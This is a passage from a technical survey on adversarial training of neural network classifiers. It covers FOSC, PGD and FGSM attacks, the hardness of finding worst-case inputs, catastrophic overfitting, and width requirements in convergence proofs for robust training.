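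*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) still relies on this assumption for a reinforcement learning method, again citing distributionally robust optimization, and lists weaker conditions that could replace it. One is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which without constraints requires the gap to be at most ‖∇ₓ g‖²/(2μ). It allows several worst inputs, but every stationary point must be a global maximum. The one-weight model at θ = 1.5 violates any constrained version of the condition, because the input 0.5 has zero FOSC and a gap of 1.5.

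Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, call such global conditions "often too restrictive in practice". They assume only a local version of the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, a generalization of PL, and let it vary with θ. A local condition can hold near the global maximum even if the loss has lower peaks elsewhere, but an attack must then start in the region where the condition holds.

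### Experiments with FOSC

Wang and colleagues also used FOSC to study real training runs, whose conditions differed greatly from the theorem's assumptions. They trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 10 steps of PGD at r = 8/255, attacked the test images in the same way, and sorted the resulting adversarial examples into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Across the groups, loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly as FOSC decreased.

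They then varied the attack's step size during training. The most robust networks had training inputs with FOSC values concentrated near zero, although the distributions of the loss were almost identical across the runs. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 40, at a step size of r/6, changed little. These results fit what FOSC measures when the loss is nearly linear over the box, which is how much further the attack could have raised the loss. FOSC does not measure whether the attack was moving toward a local maximum lower than the global one.

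FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so PGD solved the inner problem more easily early in training. Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks at this stage. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs, the final network was more robust, and PGD reached lower FOSC values late in training.

They turned this finding into a schedule called dynamic training. PGD stops perturbing an image once its FOSC falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and decreases linearly to zero by epoch 100 of 120. They compared dynamic training with standard PGD training and an earlier curriculum method that gradually increases the number of PGD steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. The C&W attack uses 30 steps of PGD to maximize a different loss.

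| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer | Standard | 66.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| 8-layer | Curriculum | 72.4 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| 8-layer | Dynamic | 72.2 | 42.4 | 37.3 |
| WideResNet | Standard | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet | Curriculum | 77.4 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

Dynamic training gained 2 to 3 points against PGD but at most 1 point against C&W. These are single figures with no spread over repeated runs, so the gains, especially those against C&W, could be noise.

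The theorem does not explain the gains. It allows weak attacks early in training, since only the average FOSC matters, but it gives no reason why they should help. It also concerns the gradient on the training set, whereas the table reports accuracy on test images. The algorithm does not enforce the theorem's condition on FOSC either, because PGD stops after 10 steps even if an image is still above the threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples may hold back feature learning at the start of training.

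Weak early attacks also save computation. *Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) begins with a few large PGD steps and moves gradually to many small ones. It reports similar or slightly better robustness in a third to a half of the usual training time. Its convergence theorem again assumes strong concavity and has a floor of 5L²_θx δ². The paper defines δ as the largest distance between an attacked image and the original, so the floor doesn't fall as the attack gets closer to the worst input.

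## What gradient-based attacks can be proved to find

Jin and colleagues' theorem requires an attack whose loss is always close to the true maximum. Strong concavity would guarantee such an attack, but it does not hold for ReLU networks. Unless P = NP, no efficient attack can guarantee a loss close to the maximum on every ReLU network. The positive results cover only special cases, such as small perturbation radii, random weights, or two-layer networks on easy data.

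### Why the exact maximum is hard to find

Computing the worst allowed input is NP-hard, as Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2021) note in *Understanding Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*. Croce and Hein (2018) note in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* that finding the smallest change that fools a network is also NP-hard, and that exact mixed-integer methods do not scale to large networks.

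A short construction shows where the hardness comes from. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies p clauses at once, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". Give a network one input xᵢ in [0, 1] for each of the q variables. Let Sⱼ be the sum of the three entries in clause j, where a negated variable counts as 1 − xᵢ, and define:

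F(x) = Σⱼ min(1, Sⱼ) + p Σᵢ |2xᵢ − 1|

F is a two-layer ReLU network, because min(1, S) = 1 − ReLU(1 − S) and |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Moving xᵢ a distance d to the nearer of 0 and 1 lowers the first sum by at most pd and raises the second term by 2pd. The maximum is therefore at a corner of the box, where every variable is true or false, and it equals pq plus the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. An attack that always came within less than 1 of this maximum would solve 3-SAT, so getting close to the maximum can be as hard as reaching it.

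NP-hardness concerns the worst-case network, and training does not normally produce networks that encode logic problems. The hardness result rules out a general theorem, but theorems about particular kinds of network are still possible.

Random search can also miss counterexamples. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that if they fill a fraction v of the allowed set, N independent uniform samples miss all of them with probability (1 − v)^N. With v at one in a million and N = 1,000, that probability is 99.9%. A failed search proves robustness only if counterexamples are known to fill some minimum volume if any exist, or if the search provably covers the whole set.

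### Where gradient steps stop

Gradients guide the search only where the loss has a slope. In Liang and colleagues' example, the loss is max(θx′, 0)² and the clean input is 0. At θ = 1, the loss is flat for every x′ ≤ 0, so PGD started from the clean input never moves and training stops. A random start in [−1, 1] is positive half the time, and PGD then reaches the worst input, x′ = 1. PGD training draws a new start each time it uses an image, so about half of its updates here have no effect, but it does not get stuck. Mądry and colleagues also cite these new starts as their reason for not restarting PGD several times per batch.

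With more inputs, a random start can be almost certain to miss the region where the slope is nonzero. The unit ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9.5), with inputs between 0 and 1, is zero except near one corner of the box. The region where it is positive takes up one part in 3.7 billion of the box's volume, and PGD does not move from any start outside that region.

If the loss is smooth, gradient attacks do reach nearly stationary inputs. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly moves part of the way toward the corner that the gradient's signs pick out. They measure progress by FOSC, the further increase in loss that the tangent plane predicts. After t steps, the lowest FOSC so far is at most:

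max{2h₀, L_xx D²} / √(t + 1)

Here h₀ is the initial attack gap, L_xx is the Lipschitz constant of the input gradient, and D is the diameter of the allowed set. (The paper prints D instead of D², but the units require the square.) For a CIFAR-10 box with r = 8/255, D² is 12.1. Even with L_xx = 1, the bound guarantees a FOSC of 0.01 only after about 1.5 million steps. Without concavity, a small FOSC doesn't imply a small attack gap.

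PGD with sign steps of fixed length may never converge. If the loss peaks at an input value of 0.55, PGD starting at 0.5 with steps of 0.1 alternates between 0.5 and 0.6 forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that such cycles often form around images that the attack cannot make the model misclassify. Once PGD returns to an earlier input, all further steps repeat old ones. Stopping when this happens often cut the number of iterations by a factor of 10 on several ImageNet models, with no loss of attack strength.

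Attacks that adapt their steps can keep improving for much longer. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on 85 ImageNet images. AutoAttack's default limits usually stopped the search too early, and even the longer ones may have been too short for some images.

### The smaller-set argument

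In the smaller-set argument from the section on Danskin's theorem, Mądry and colleagues treat a local maximum as the global maximum over part of the allowed set. The argument shows that a small enough step lowers the loss at the input the attack found, provided the gradient there isn't zero.

But any input x̂ maximizes the loss over some smaller set, because that set can contain x̂ alone. The argument then reduces to ordinary gradient descent on a fixed input. It applies equally well to an attack that returns the clean image, so it cannot show that training lowers the robust loss. In the one-weight model at θ = 1.5, a step with η = 0.1 based on the input 0.5 lowers the loss at that input from 0.063 to 0.056 but raises the robust loss from 1.56 to 1.66.

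The experimental argument in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" is stronger. Because 100,000 restarts of PGD around an image ended at very similar losses, the paper conjectures that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. It also acknowledges that isolated maxima with a much larger loss could exist.

If the basin of such a maximum contained a fraction v of the starting points, 100,000 restarts would all miss it with probability (1 − v)^100,000, which is below 5% once v exceeds about 0.00003. In high dimensions, a basin of that volume can still be wide. For example, a box that covers half the range of 15 pixel values and the full range of the other 3,057 has a volume fraction of 2⁻¹⁵, also about 0.00003.

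### Small radii and random weights

For a smooth loss, a small radius is enough to bound the attack gap. The loss differs from its tangent plane at x by at most L_xx‖x′ − x‖²/2, and no input in the box is farther than r√d from x. FGSM maximizes the tangent plane exactly, so its gap is at most twice this error:

e ≤ L_xx r² d

For CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255, the bound is 3.02 L_xx, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 would require L_xx to be at most 0.0033. Nothing in the training update keeps L_xx small. Halving the radius divides the bound by four.

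Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, prove a result about PGD itself. They study a two-layer network with random weights, as at the start of training, and with the softplus activation log(1 + e^z), a smooth relative of ReLU. The loss is the squared error, and the allowed set is a Euclidean ball. Their theorem needs the following conditions, up to constants:

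- the width m is at least d^(5/2);
- the radius r is below 1/(log m)²;
- the attack's step size α is below both 1/(log m)² and r²;
- the prediction error stays away from zero throughout the ball.

With high probability, PGD then comes within a distance of order √α of a local maximum after about 1/α² steps. The gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so PGD keeps making progress until it reaches the surface, which has no saddle points where it could get stuck.

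For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, d^(5/2) is about 520 million hidden units. The result also doesn't cover weights that training has changed. A local maximum can still have a large attack gap. Deng and colleagues show that scaling the inputs down makes the local maxima concentrate, which may partly explain why PGD's final losses are so similar.

### A guarantee for two-layer networks

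Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, analyse PGD together with the training loop around it. Their network has m hidden units and a single output:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x), where σ(z) = max(sz, z)

The activation σ is a leaky ReLU, with slope s between 0 and 1 for negative inputs. Training changes only the hidden weights W, and each output weight aⱼ stays at its initial value, κ or −κ. The label y is 1 or −1, so z = y f(x′) is positive when the network classifies x′ correctly. The allowed set is a Euclidean ball of radius r.

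Training lowers the usual logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), but the attack raises a reflected version of it:

−ℓ(−z) = −log(1 + e^z)

The usual loss and the reflected loss both rise as z falls, so they have the same worst input, but their slopes differ. At z = 10, where the network is confidently right, the slope is about 0.00005 in size for the usual loss and nearly 1 for the reflected loss. An attack that follows the raw gradient of the usual loss therefore barely moves there. Sign steps remove this difference because they don't depend on the gradient's length.

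In an experiment on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, PGD attacked a network with ordinary training in a ball of radius 2. It caused 0.3% error using the usual loss and 25.6% using the reflected loss.

Theorem 3.2 describes how good the attack is. Let ‖W‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared hidden weights. The theorem assumes that some allowed input x* is wrong by a clear margin:

y f(x*) ≤ −b‖W‖, with b ≥ 2r(1 − s)κ√m

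PGD starts at the clean input, takes T steps of size α ≤ 1/(κ²m‖W‖²), and returns the best input x̂ along the way. If P(x′) is the probability that the network gives the wrong label at x′, then:

P(x*) ≤ 2P(x̂) + 4r²/(αT)

The proof tracks the distance from PGD's current input to x*. The gradient describes the network exactly on the linear piece around the current input, but x* may lie on another piece, where some units have switched. The condition on b ensures that the switched units account for at most half of the margin at x*. The proof assumes the two inputs are at most r apart, but two points in the ball can be 2r apart, so the safe condition is b ≥ 4r(1 − s)κ√m.

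The factor of 2 remains however long PGD runs. If the wrong label has a 90% probability at the worst input, the theorem guarantees only 45% at the input PGD finds, which is too low to guarantee a misclassification. A sharper intermediate inequality in the proof guarantees that, in the limit of many steps, PGD finds a misclassified input whenever the wrong-label probability at the worst input exceeds 85%.

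Even so, the attack gap can be large. If y f(x*) = −10, the loss at x* is 10.0, but the proof guarantees a loss of only 4.3 at the input PGD finds. A gap of 5.7 is far too large for Jin and colleagues' theorem to be useful.

Mianjy and Arora use a different argument for the outer loop. They assume that every input has length at most R and that the data are linearly separable with margin γ > r. This means some unit vector v satisfies y(v · x) ≥ γ for every example, so no allowed change can move an input across the separating plane. Each update increases the weights' alignment with v by an amount proportional to (γ − r)P(x̂), while ‖W‖ grows only like the square root of the number of updates. The alignment cannot grow faster than ‖W‖, so P(x̂) must become small.

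This part of the argument holds for any attack, even one that returns the clean input. The quality of PGD matters only at the end, where Theorem 3.2 implies that P(x*) is small if P(x̂) is small.

Theorem 3.4 combines the two parts. Each update uses a fresh example from the data distribution and a step size η ≤ 1/(κ²m(R + r)²), and the initial weights satisfy ‖W‖ ≤ ω. For a target ε, the two iteration counts are:

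- training updates: at most 64(R + r)²(1 + ωγsκ√m ε) / ((γ − r)²s²ε²)
- PGD steps per update: at least 8r²/(αε)

At some point during these updates, the expected share of inputs with an attack as bad as x* is at most 2ε. The guarantee covers new inputs from the distribution as well as the training points.

For a numerical case, take κ = 1/√m, R = ω = 1, γ = 0.5, r = 0.1, s = 0.8 and ε = 0.05. The first count is:

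64 · 1.21 · 1.02 / (0.16 · 0.64 · 0.0025) ≈ 309,000 updates

With the largest permitted α, the second count is 1.6‖W‖² steps. Two steps are enough at the start, but the proof allows ‖W‖² to reach 765,000, and each attack would then need 1.2 million steps. In the worst case, guaranteeing that at most 10% of inputs have such an attack takes about 190 billion attack steps in total.

The condition on b is a more serious limitation. Moving an input by r changes y f by at most rκ√m‖W‖, so no attack on a correctly classified input can push y f below −rκ√m‖W‖. If s is 0.5 or less, even the condition as stated makes b at least rκ√m, and the theorem then counts attacks only on inputs that the network already misclassifies. With the safe condition, this happens for every s up to 0.75, which includes common choices such as 0.01. In the numerical case, b must be at least 0.08 and the largest possible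 drop is 0.1‖W‖, so the theorem counts attacks on a correctly classified input only if its y f is below 0.02‖W‖ before the attack.

A corollary allows an arbitrarily small b by shrinking κ, but this shrinks the network's output by the same factor, so the condition covers the same attacks as before. The guarantee covers every successful attack only when s = 1, which makes the network linear. A linear classifier is enough for linearly separable data.

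The experiments also suggest that training can succeed with a weak attack. On the two MNIST digits, training with the usual loss in the attack reduced the error under the reflected attack from 25.6% to 3.4%, and training with the reflected loss reduced it to 0.8%. On CIFAR-10, with 16 attack steps and r = 8/255, the two losses gave almost the same robust accuracy, 48.9% and 48.8%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

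A weak attack can also ruin training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at r = 8/255. In one epoch, validation accuracy under ten PGD steps fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network continued to resist FGSM. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 for all three random seeds in a follow-up that saved the weights every 100 batches. Two consecutive checkpoints show how abrupt it was:

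| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten PGD steps | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The attack loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the way, but accuracy under PGD dropped by 69–77% of its value. The training labels were smoothed, which makes the loss look somewhat flatter than it is. Under the usual definition, smoothing of 0.4 keeps the loss above about 1.44 even for a perfect fit, so a 7.5% change in the loss is more than 7.5% of the range that training can affect.

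Mądry and colleagues' wider FGSM-trained network, like their smaller one, failed against PGD. Its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD. Its robust loss on these images was therefore at least 0.69, the minimum loss for a misclassified input, even though it seemed to have nearly solved the training problem with FGSM as the attack.

Adding a few attack steps may not reveal the collapse. In Pan's run, accuracy under three PGD steps of size 2/255 rose to 86% while a ten-step attack broke the network.

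Whether FGSM training collapses also depends partly on chance. In a control experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), it collapsed on one of three seeds and reached 49.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on the other two. The initial weights and the radius matter too. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM collapsed at a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, while fine-tuning a pretrained transformer on the same dataset was stable below 16 or 24, depending on which parameters were tuned. The difference fits the bound L_xx r²d if pretraining keeps the curvature low, but the different architectures could also explain it.

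Pan's method resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan added the reset to a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. None of four runs with the reset collapsed, although Pan calculates that this result is consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts too. It can also miss a collapse because it relies on PGD for detection. One collapsed run kept a high validation accuracy under PGD while losing its robustness on test images.

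### PGD compared with exact search

PGD sometimes misses very few of the inputs that can be attacked. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), a verifier proved that at least 88% of inputs were robust at r = 0.1, so at most 12% could be broken. PGD broke 12% of inputs for one network and 10% for another, so it missed at most about 2% of all inputs.

PGD does worse when the counterexamples are near the edge of the allowed set. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used exact search to find the smallest change that fools each MNIST network on each image. PGD nearly always succeeded when that change was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the change approached the limit r. The paper suggests that someone could exploit this to train networks that only appear robust.

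In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such networks to test verifiers. They trained 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 inputs, to misclassify chosen points near the corners of the allowed boxes and to resist PGD everywhere else. Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average only 0.0003 and 0.0007 from a correctly classified input, while the boxes had radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

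The planted errors were deliberately slight. The training target was a score difference of 0.01 between the wrong and right labels, which corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 0.70. The loss PGD finds can therefore be at most about 0.7 below the loss at a planted point, and the gap may be much smaller, even though the network wrongly appears robust under PGD.

Exact methods can find such points in simple enough networks. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) reports a verifier for networks that compute polynomials of their input. The verifier found a counterexample in every instance where one had been planted, in under six seconds on average, and in 20–60% of the instances where none had been.

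## Wide networks: convergence for any attack

For very wide networks, convergence can be proved without any condition on the quality of the attack. Even if the attack is weak or changes abruptly with the parameters, training brings the attack loss close to the lowest robust loss available near the starting weights. Gao and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind, but they needed a width exponential in the input dimension to show that a robust network exists near the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues reduced this width to a polynomial. Both results require networks far wider than any in use and guarantee a low loss only at the inputs that the attack returns.

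### The lazy regime

Consider a two-layer network with m hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ ReLU(wₛ · x)

Each output weight aₛ is 1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Training changes only the vectors wₛ, which start as random Gaussians, and every input x has length 1. If every wₛ moves a distance 1/√m in the direction that changes the output most, the output can change by as much as 1, because each of the m units contributes up to 1/m. With a million units, each wₛ moves only 0.001, compared with an initial length of about 55 for a network that takes CIFAR-10 images.

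Moves this small hardly affect which units are active. For a given input x, wₛ · x is standard normal at initialization, so it lies within 0.001 of zero for about 800 of the million units, and only these can switch on or off. If none switched, the output would be exactly linear in the weights. Each switch adds an error of at most one millionth, so the network departs from linearity by at most about 0.0008. This error shrinks like 1/√m as the width m grows.

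Researchers call this the lazy regime. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights barely changes during training, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. The dot products of these gradients at pairs of inputs form the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which stays constant in this regime and measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another.

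Ordinary training needs near-linearity only at the n training points. An attack picks its inputs after seeing the weights, so it could find the rare inputs where the linear approximation fails. The approximation must therefore hold at all allowed inputs at once. Both proofs cover the sphere of inputs with a fine net of points and bound the probability of failure at each one. The number of points grows exponentially with the dimension d, so the probability at each must be exponentially small. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bounds used for ordinary training would have required a width exponential in d. They tightened the bound on the failure probability to about exp(−m^(1/3)), which makes a width m of order d³ sufficient for this step (d³ is 29 billion for CIFAR-10).

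Gao and colleagues handle inputs between the net's points by treating a change in the input as a change in the weights. In their deep network, a small shift in the input has the same effect on the later layers as a small shift in the first trained weight matrix. A bound that holds for all nearby weights therefore holds for all nearby inputs.

### The attack as an opponent

The usual losses are convex in the network's output. If the output is nearly linear in θ, the loss at any fixed input is nearly convex in θ. For all parameters θ and θ′ near the start and every allowed input x′:

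g(θ′, x′) ≥ g(θ, x′) + ⟨∇_θ g(θ, x′), θ′ − θ⟩ − ξ

Here ξ is an error that vanishes as the width m grows. In a two-layer network with a smooth activation, it is proportional to ‖θ′ − θ‖²/√m, so the weak-convexity constant β in Jin and colleagues' theorem would decrease in proportion to 1/√m.

The rest of the proof comes from online learning, which studies decisions made in rounds against an opponent. In round t, the inputs x̂ᵢ that the attack returns against the parameters θₜ fix a loss function:

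Fₜ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(x̂ᵢ), yᵢ)

At each step t, training incurs the loss Fₜ(θₜ), which equals the attack loss L_A(θₜ), and takes a gradient step on Fₜ. If the functions Fₜ are convex, gradient descent's average loss is almost as low as that of any fixed θ* chosen in hindsight, even if an adversary chooses the functions.

Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest robust loss in a given neighbourhood of the start. The inputs that the attack chose against θₜ are allowed inputs, so they cannot hurt θ* more than its own worst inputs do:

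Fₜ(θ*) ≤ φ(θ*)

The proof uses no other fact about the attack. The rest follows the subgradient argument for tied inputs, with the attack loss in place of φ(θ) and the error ξ added. If D is the starting distance to θ* and G bounds the length of the gradients, then over T rounds:

average of L_A(θₜ) ≤ φ(θ*) + D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + ξ

The attack loss may be discontinuous in θ, because a tiny change in the weights can make the attack return a different input. The proof still holds because it differentiates only Fₜ, whose inputs stay fixed during the step, and never compares the attack's output at two parameter settings. Fiez and colleagues differentiate through the attack, so they need its output to vary smoothly. The opponent here could also be a formal verifier, which a later section examines.

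Liang and colleagues' example shows the weakness of the result. In it, an attack that always returns x′ = 0 leaves θ stuck at 1. The loss is convex in θ, so the bound holds with ξ = 0. The attack loss is zero from the first round, which satisfies the guarantee, but the robust loss stays at 1.

The average robust loss over the rounds is at most the right-hand side of the bound plus the average attack gap, so an average gap of 0.01 raises the upper limit on the loss by 0.01. This is much better than in Jin and colleagues' theorem, where the same gap could leave a large gradient. But a robustness guarantee still requires a bound on the gap.

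### The two theorems of Gao and colleagues

Theorem 4.1 covers a ReLU network with H trained layers of m units each, between a first and a last layer that keep their random starting values. All inputs have length 1, including the attacked ones. The loss must be convex, smooth and Lipschitz in the output, and cross-entropy qualifies. After every update, the training program projects the weights back so that each trained matrix stays within R/√m of its starting value, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes. For a target accuracy ε, the conditions are as follows, up to constants:

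- width m of at least R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, and at least d²;
- step size η of at most ε/(mH²);
- about R²/(mεη) updates, which is at least R²H²/ε².

With high probability, the attack loss at one of these updates is then at most φ(θ*) + ε, where θ* is the most robust network in the permitted neighbourhood. (The last line of the published proof reverses the difference of the two losses, but the steps before it give the stated result.) With full batches, the training program already computes the attack loss at every update, so it can keep the weights with the lowest loss. The best weights can't be selected this way under Jin and colleagues' theorem, because the envelope gradient is not observable.

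The neighbourhood is tiny, since a trained matrix starts with a norm of about √(2m) and its permitted relative change is of order R/m. The error ξ also shrinks slowly, like m^(−1/6) apart from a logarithm, so halving ε multiplies the required width by 128. With R = H = 1, ε = 0.1 and all hidden constants set to 1, the theorem requires 10 million units but only 100 updates. With three trained layers, it requires 430 trillion units. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that depth can only worsen their bound.

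Theorem 5.1 drops the projection for two-layer networks with a smooth activation. The neighbourhood now has radius R because the formula for a network of width m contains the factor 1/√m. The theorem requires a width m of order R⁴/ε², a step size η of order ε and about √m/η updates. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that means roughly a million units and 10,000 updates.

Without projection, the weights could leave the region where the near-convexity holds. The proof shows that if they do, the attack loss must already have come within ε of φ(θ*) at some earlier update. To escape, the weights must move more than 3R from the start, which puts them at least 2R from θ*. They began at most R from θ*, so their squared distance from it must grow by a factor of at least 4. Whenever the attack loss is clearly above φ(θ*), an update moves the weights closer to θ*, except for a slight outward drift caused by the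 remaining curvature. Over the whole run, this drift can multiply the squared distance by at most e, about 2.72, which is not enough to escape. Gao and colleagues conjecture that deep networks do not need the projection in practice either.

### Does a robust network exist near the start?

Both theorems compare training with φ(θ*), which might be large. If no network near the starting weights is robust, they promise nothing useful.

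Gao and colleagues first assume without proof that, for any ε, some function built from the kernel comes within ε of the right label at every allowed input (Assumption 5.2). A wide enough two-layer network can approximate this function with small changes to its random starting weights. The required R then depends on the data, the allowed input changes and ε, but not on the width.

For one activation, the squared ReLU, they prove the assumption and calculate the width, which is of order (1/ε)^(d+1) up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on the data. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3072) and ε = 0.1, this gives 10^3073 units, ignoring the logarithmic factor and the constant.

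The exponent arises because the network must be accurate at every allowed input, whereas earlier results on random features control the mean squared error over the sphere. If the imitation is off by ε at one point, it must be off by a similar amount in a small patch around that point, with a radius proportional to ε, because neither function can change abruptly. On a sphere with d − 1 dimensions, the patch has an area proportional to ε^(d−1), so it contributes about ε² · ε^(d−1) = ε^(d+1) to the mean squared error. To rule out such a patch anywhere, the network must bring the mean squared error below that amount. The paper describes its existence results as only "qualitative guidance".

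### A polynomial width for separated data

Zhang and colleagues avoid this argument by constructing a robust network explicitly. They use the ordinary ReLU, and their attack may move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most r. (They write ρ for r.) They assume that any two training inputs are at least δ apart and define the separation γ by:

0 < γ ≤ δ(δ − 2r)

So δ must exceed 2r, which keeps the allowed sets of different training points apart. The condition applies even to pairs with the same label.

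The construction measures how close an input x is to each training input xᵢ by their dot product. For vectors of length 1, ‖x − xᵢ‖² = 2 − 2⟨x, xᵢ⟩, so an attacked version of xᵢ has a dot product with xᵢ of at least 1 − r²/2. Its dot product with any other training input is at most 1 − (δ − r)²/2. A step function that is 1 above the higher threshold and 0 below the lower one would identify the right training point, and this sum would return its label:

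f*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ q(⟨xᵢ, x⟩), with q close to the step function

The two thresholds are δ(δ − 2r)/2 apart, and this gap determines γ. For points drawn at random from the input space that Zhang and colleagues use, δ is about 1.22 when d is large. With r = 0.05, q has to rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between 0.31 and 0.999. A polynomial q can do this accurately enough if its degree is about (24/γ) ln(48n/ε), which grows as the gap narrows. Zhang and colleagues then show that a wide network can reproduce such a polynomial at all inputs with only small changes to its starting weights.

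Their Theorem 4.1 combines this network with the online-learning argument. The loss must be convex and Lipschitz, and zero when the output equals the label, as the absolute error is. The theorem requires:

- width m of at least a polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ);
- step size η of order ε/m^(1/3);
- about R²/ε² updates, where R is a polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ).

With high probability, the attack loss then falls to ε or below at some update. Training needs no projection, because the gradient for each hidden unit has norm at most m^(−1/3), so the units cannot move far in the given number of steps. Zhang and colleagues call the result a low robust training loss, but they bound the loss at the inputs produced by whichever attack training uses. This equals the robust loss as defined here only if that attack always finds the worst input.

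The separation between training images strongly affects the exponent 1/γ. If two images are nearly identical, with δ = 0.15 and r = 0.05, then γ is at most 0.0075 and the exponent is at least 133. In a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, Zhang and colleagues found few with a very close neighbour. They suggest leaving those few out and counting them as errors.

### How wide is wide enough?

The table sets ε = 0.1 and all hidden constants to 1, so it shows only the rough scale of each requirement.

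| Result | Required width | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, deep ReLU | R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and d² | 10⁷ for R = H = 1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Gao and colleagues, two layers, smooth | R⁴/ε² | 10⁶ for R = 10 |
| Gao and colleagues, with a robust network guaranteed | (1/ε)^(d+1) | 10^3073 for CIFAR-10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, training step only | n⁸ and (R²/ε)²⁴ | 4 · 10³⁷ for R = 1 and n = 50,000 |

The first two rows do not establish whether the neighbourhood contains a robust network, although they look almost practical. The last row uses the smallest R that the theorem allows, but the existence proof gives a far larger R, which grows with the coefficients of the polynomial q. For n = 50,000 and γ = 1, the degree is bounded by 408 and the coefficients by about 10^737. Substituting 10^737 for R in (R²/ε)²⁴ gives a width of more than 10^35,000.

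By this count, the polynomial bound is larger than the exponential one for CIFAR-10 and is smaller only when inputs have tens of thousands of coordinates. The comparison is crude, since the exponential bound also includes an unspecified constant that depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues improve how the width scales with d when γ is fixed. Both theorems require networks far wider than those people train, whose layers have hundreds or thousands of units.

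Lower bounds on the size of a robust network are much milder. Gao and colleagues measure a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the class can assign every possible combination of two labels. They prove that a class able to robustly fit any n points that are more than 2r apart, with any labels, must have a VC dimension of at least order nd. Fitting the points without robustness takes a VC dimension of at most order n log n.

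Their proof uses n/2 tight clusters of d points each, arranged so that a plane can separate any subset of a cluster from the rest. For any given labelling, a ball of radius r on one side of the plane covers the cluster's positive points, and a second ball of the same radius on the other side covers its negative points. A classifier that is robust at the centres of both balls must label all d points correctly. Robustness at n centres therefore requires the ability to fit every labelling of nd/2 points, or 77 million points for CIFAR-10.

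A two-layer network of width m has about md weights, and its VC dimension is at most of order md log(md). The bound therefore requires a width of only about n/(2 log(md)), or one to two thousand units for CIFAR-10 with the constants again set to 1. This fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that robust training needs larger networks than ordinary training. The convergence proofs assume a width more than 30 orders of magnitude larger than what is known to be necessary. The lower bound covers arbitrary labels, and real labels are easier to fit, so an even smaller network might be enough.

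### Are lazily trained networks robust at all?

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that seems to contradict both existence proofs. It considers the set of all two-layer ReLU networks, of the form given at the start of this section, with each wₛ within C₀/√m of its starting value, for a constant C₀. For any given input of length 1, with high probability, one gradient step of length proportional to 1/√d flips the prediction of every network in this set. The result holds however the weights were found, including by adversarial training.

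The reason is that the network's output is small compared with its slope with respect to the input. The output of the random starting network is of order 1, and moving the weights within the set changes it by at most C₀, but the slope is at least √d/4. For a CIFAR-10 image this is about 14, so a step of length 0.07 along the gradient changes the output by about 1. Zhang and colleagues' theorem allows an r that does not shrink with d, and such an r would exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√d once d is large enough.

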